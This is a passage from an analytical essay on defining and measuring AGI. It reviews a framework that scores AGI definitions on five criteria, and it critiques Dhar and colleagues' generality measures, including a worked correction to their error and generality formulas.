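Aguilera Briones proposes DAF-AGI, a framework for judging definitions of AGI rather than systems. It is used to assess whether a definition could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived, with a score of low, partial or high on each of five criteria. The definition must provide a test whose outcome competent people would agree on. It must require breadth that someone claiming AGI can't trim afterwards to suit a system. It must also specify whether a system has to set its own goals, specify exactly whom or what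 the system is compared with, and keep its meaning over time.

| Type of definition | Clear test | Breadth | Goal-setting | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Ten abilities | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
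| Skill acquisition (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

Aguilera Briones deliberately gives no totals. A sixth part, an unscored audit, records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. He wants public institutions to be able to contest and revise definitions that companies give them, an ability he calls "definitional sovereignty".

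No type of definition scores high on everything, and the one that most easily supports the claim that AGI has arrived has the worst profile. The second finding is weaker than it looks because that type, in the first row, is an archetype that Aguilera Briones put together from popular arguments, while the other four rows describe published proposals. He left the archetype vague because those arguments are vague, and this lowered its score. Chen and colleagues' three-tier version would probably score better.

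Astra's results also suggest that "partial" would be a fairer rating than "high" for whether Chollet's definition has a clear test. It was rated "high" because the ARC puzzles and games exist. But the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games with different harnesses, and ARC Prize declined to draw a conclusion about AGI from either figure. The benchmark's exact scores don't yet show whether a system meets the definition.

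The framework is most useful for claims like Huang's. Its selection rules exclude uses of "AGI" that have no measurable content, so his post can't be scored, but the audit still applies. Huang sells the chips used to train the systems he calls AGI, and nobody else certified his announcement or could appeal it. As Aguilera Briones insists, such an interest doesn't make a statement false, but it is a good reason to ask for an independent check.

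The designers' target would also do badly by the same rules. It requires breadth but doesn't specify how widely a system must learn, how fast, compared with whom, or whether it must choose its own goals. This vagueness matters less in a working definition. Aguilera Briones lists other uses for a definition, such as coordinating researchers, forecasting or triggering safety measures, and expects each to need different weights. He doesn't list guiding a design, but a definition can serve that purpose well even if it is too vague to settle a lawsuit.

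### Whether generality needs a notion of intelligence

These disputes might be easier without the word "intelligence". Dhar and colleagues think evaluators can drop it and measure how widely and dependably a model performs. If the overlapping demands of different tasks explain why a system does well at many of them, they argue, a hidden trait behind the scores adds nothing to the explanation. They also show that models rank differently on the ARC puzzles than on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. This is weak evidence against intelligence tests, since there is little reason to expect better puzzle solvers to write answers that people prefer.

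Psychologists use "general intelligence" as a technical term for the common factor g, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out, and the debate about AI has mostly ignored this meaning. g describes how scores vary across a group, so it wouldn't settle whether a system is general. If ten models ranged from poor at everything to slightly less poor at everything, their scores would have a strong common factor, though none could do much. So Dhar and colleagues are right that evaluators can measure breadth without g.

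However, their mathematics contains a mistake. They say that testing a model on n tasks, with m questions each, gives an error that shrinks as 1/√(nm). This includes the error from asking too few questions but omits the error from choosing too few tasks, which appears in an earlier line of their proof. Suppose a model's accuracy varies across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and an evaluator asks 100 questions on each of 25 randomly chosen tasks. The limited number of questions contributes an error of at most 1 point, but the choice of tasks contributes 30/√25 = 6 points, which more questions on the same tasks would not reduce. Measuring generality more accurately would therefore require more kinds of task.

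Their formula for generality has a more serious fault. Let ψ(h) be a model's average success on tasks of difficulty h, and let h̄ be the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds at. Then

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 / S

For a system that succeeds at every task up to difficulty H and at nothing harder, S² is H³/12. If the simple learner's limit is 1 and the adult's is 4, the simple learner scores about 3.5 and the adult about 0.43. The adult can do everything the simple learner can and much more, yet counts as one eighth as general. A system that could do only the easiest tasks would score higher than both. The formula is meant to follow Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, who wanted to keep generality separate from capability, but in this form it penalises capability.

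The plain average that Dhar and colleagues also propose doesn't have this problem, and an evaluator can use it without any theory of intelligence. But it covers only the tasks somebody thought to include, and a designer wants to know how a system would do on unforeseen ones. A hidden trait was supposed to predict that. Evaluators can partly make up for its absence by including tasks that test learning. One task might be to learn an unfamiliar card game in 20 hands and still play it well a week later, with a new game for every test. The fixed expert would score zero on this task, however many card games it already knew.
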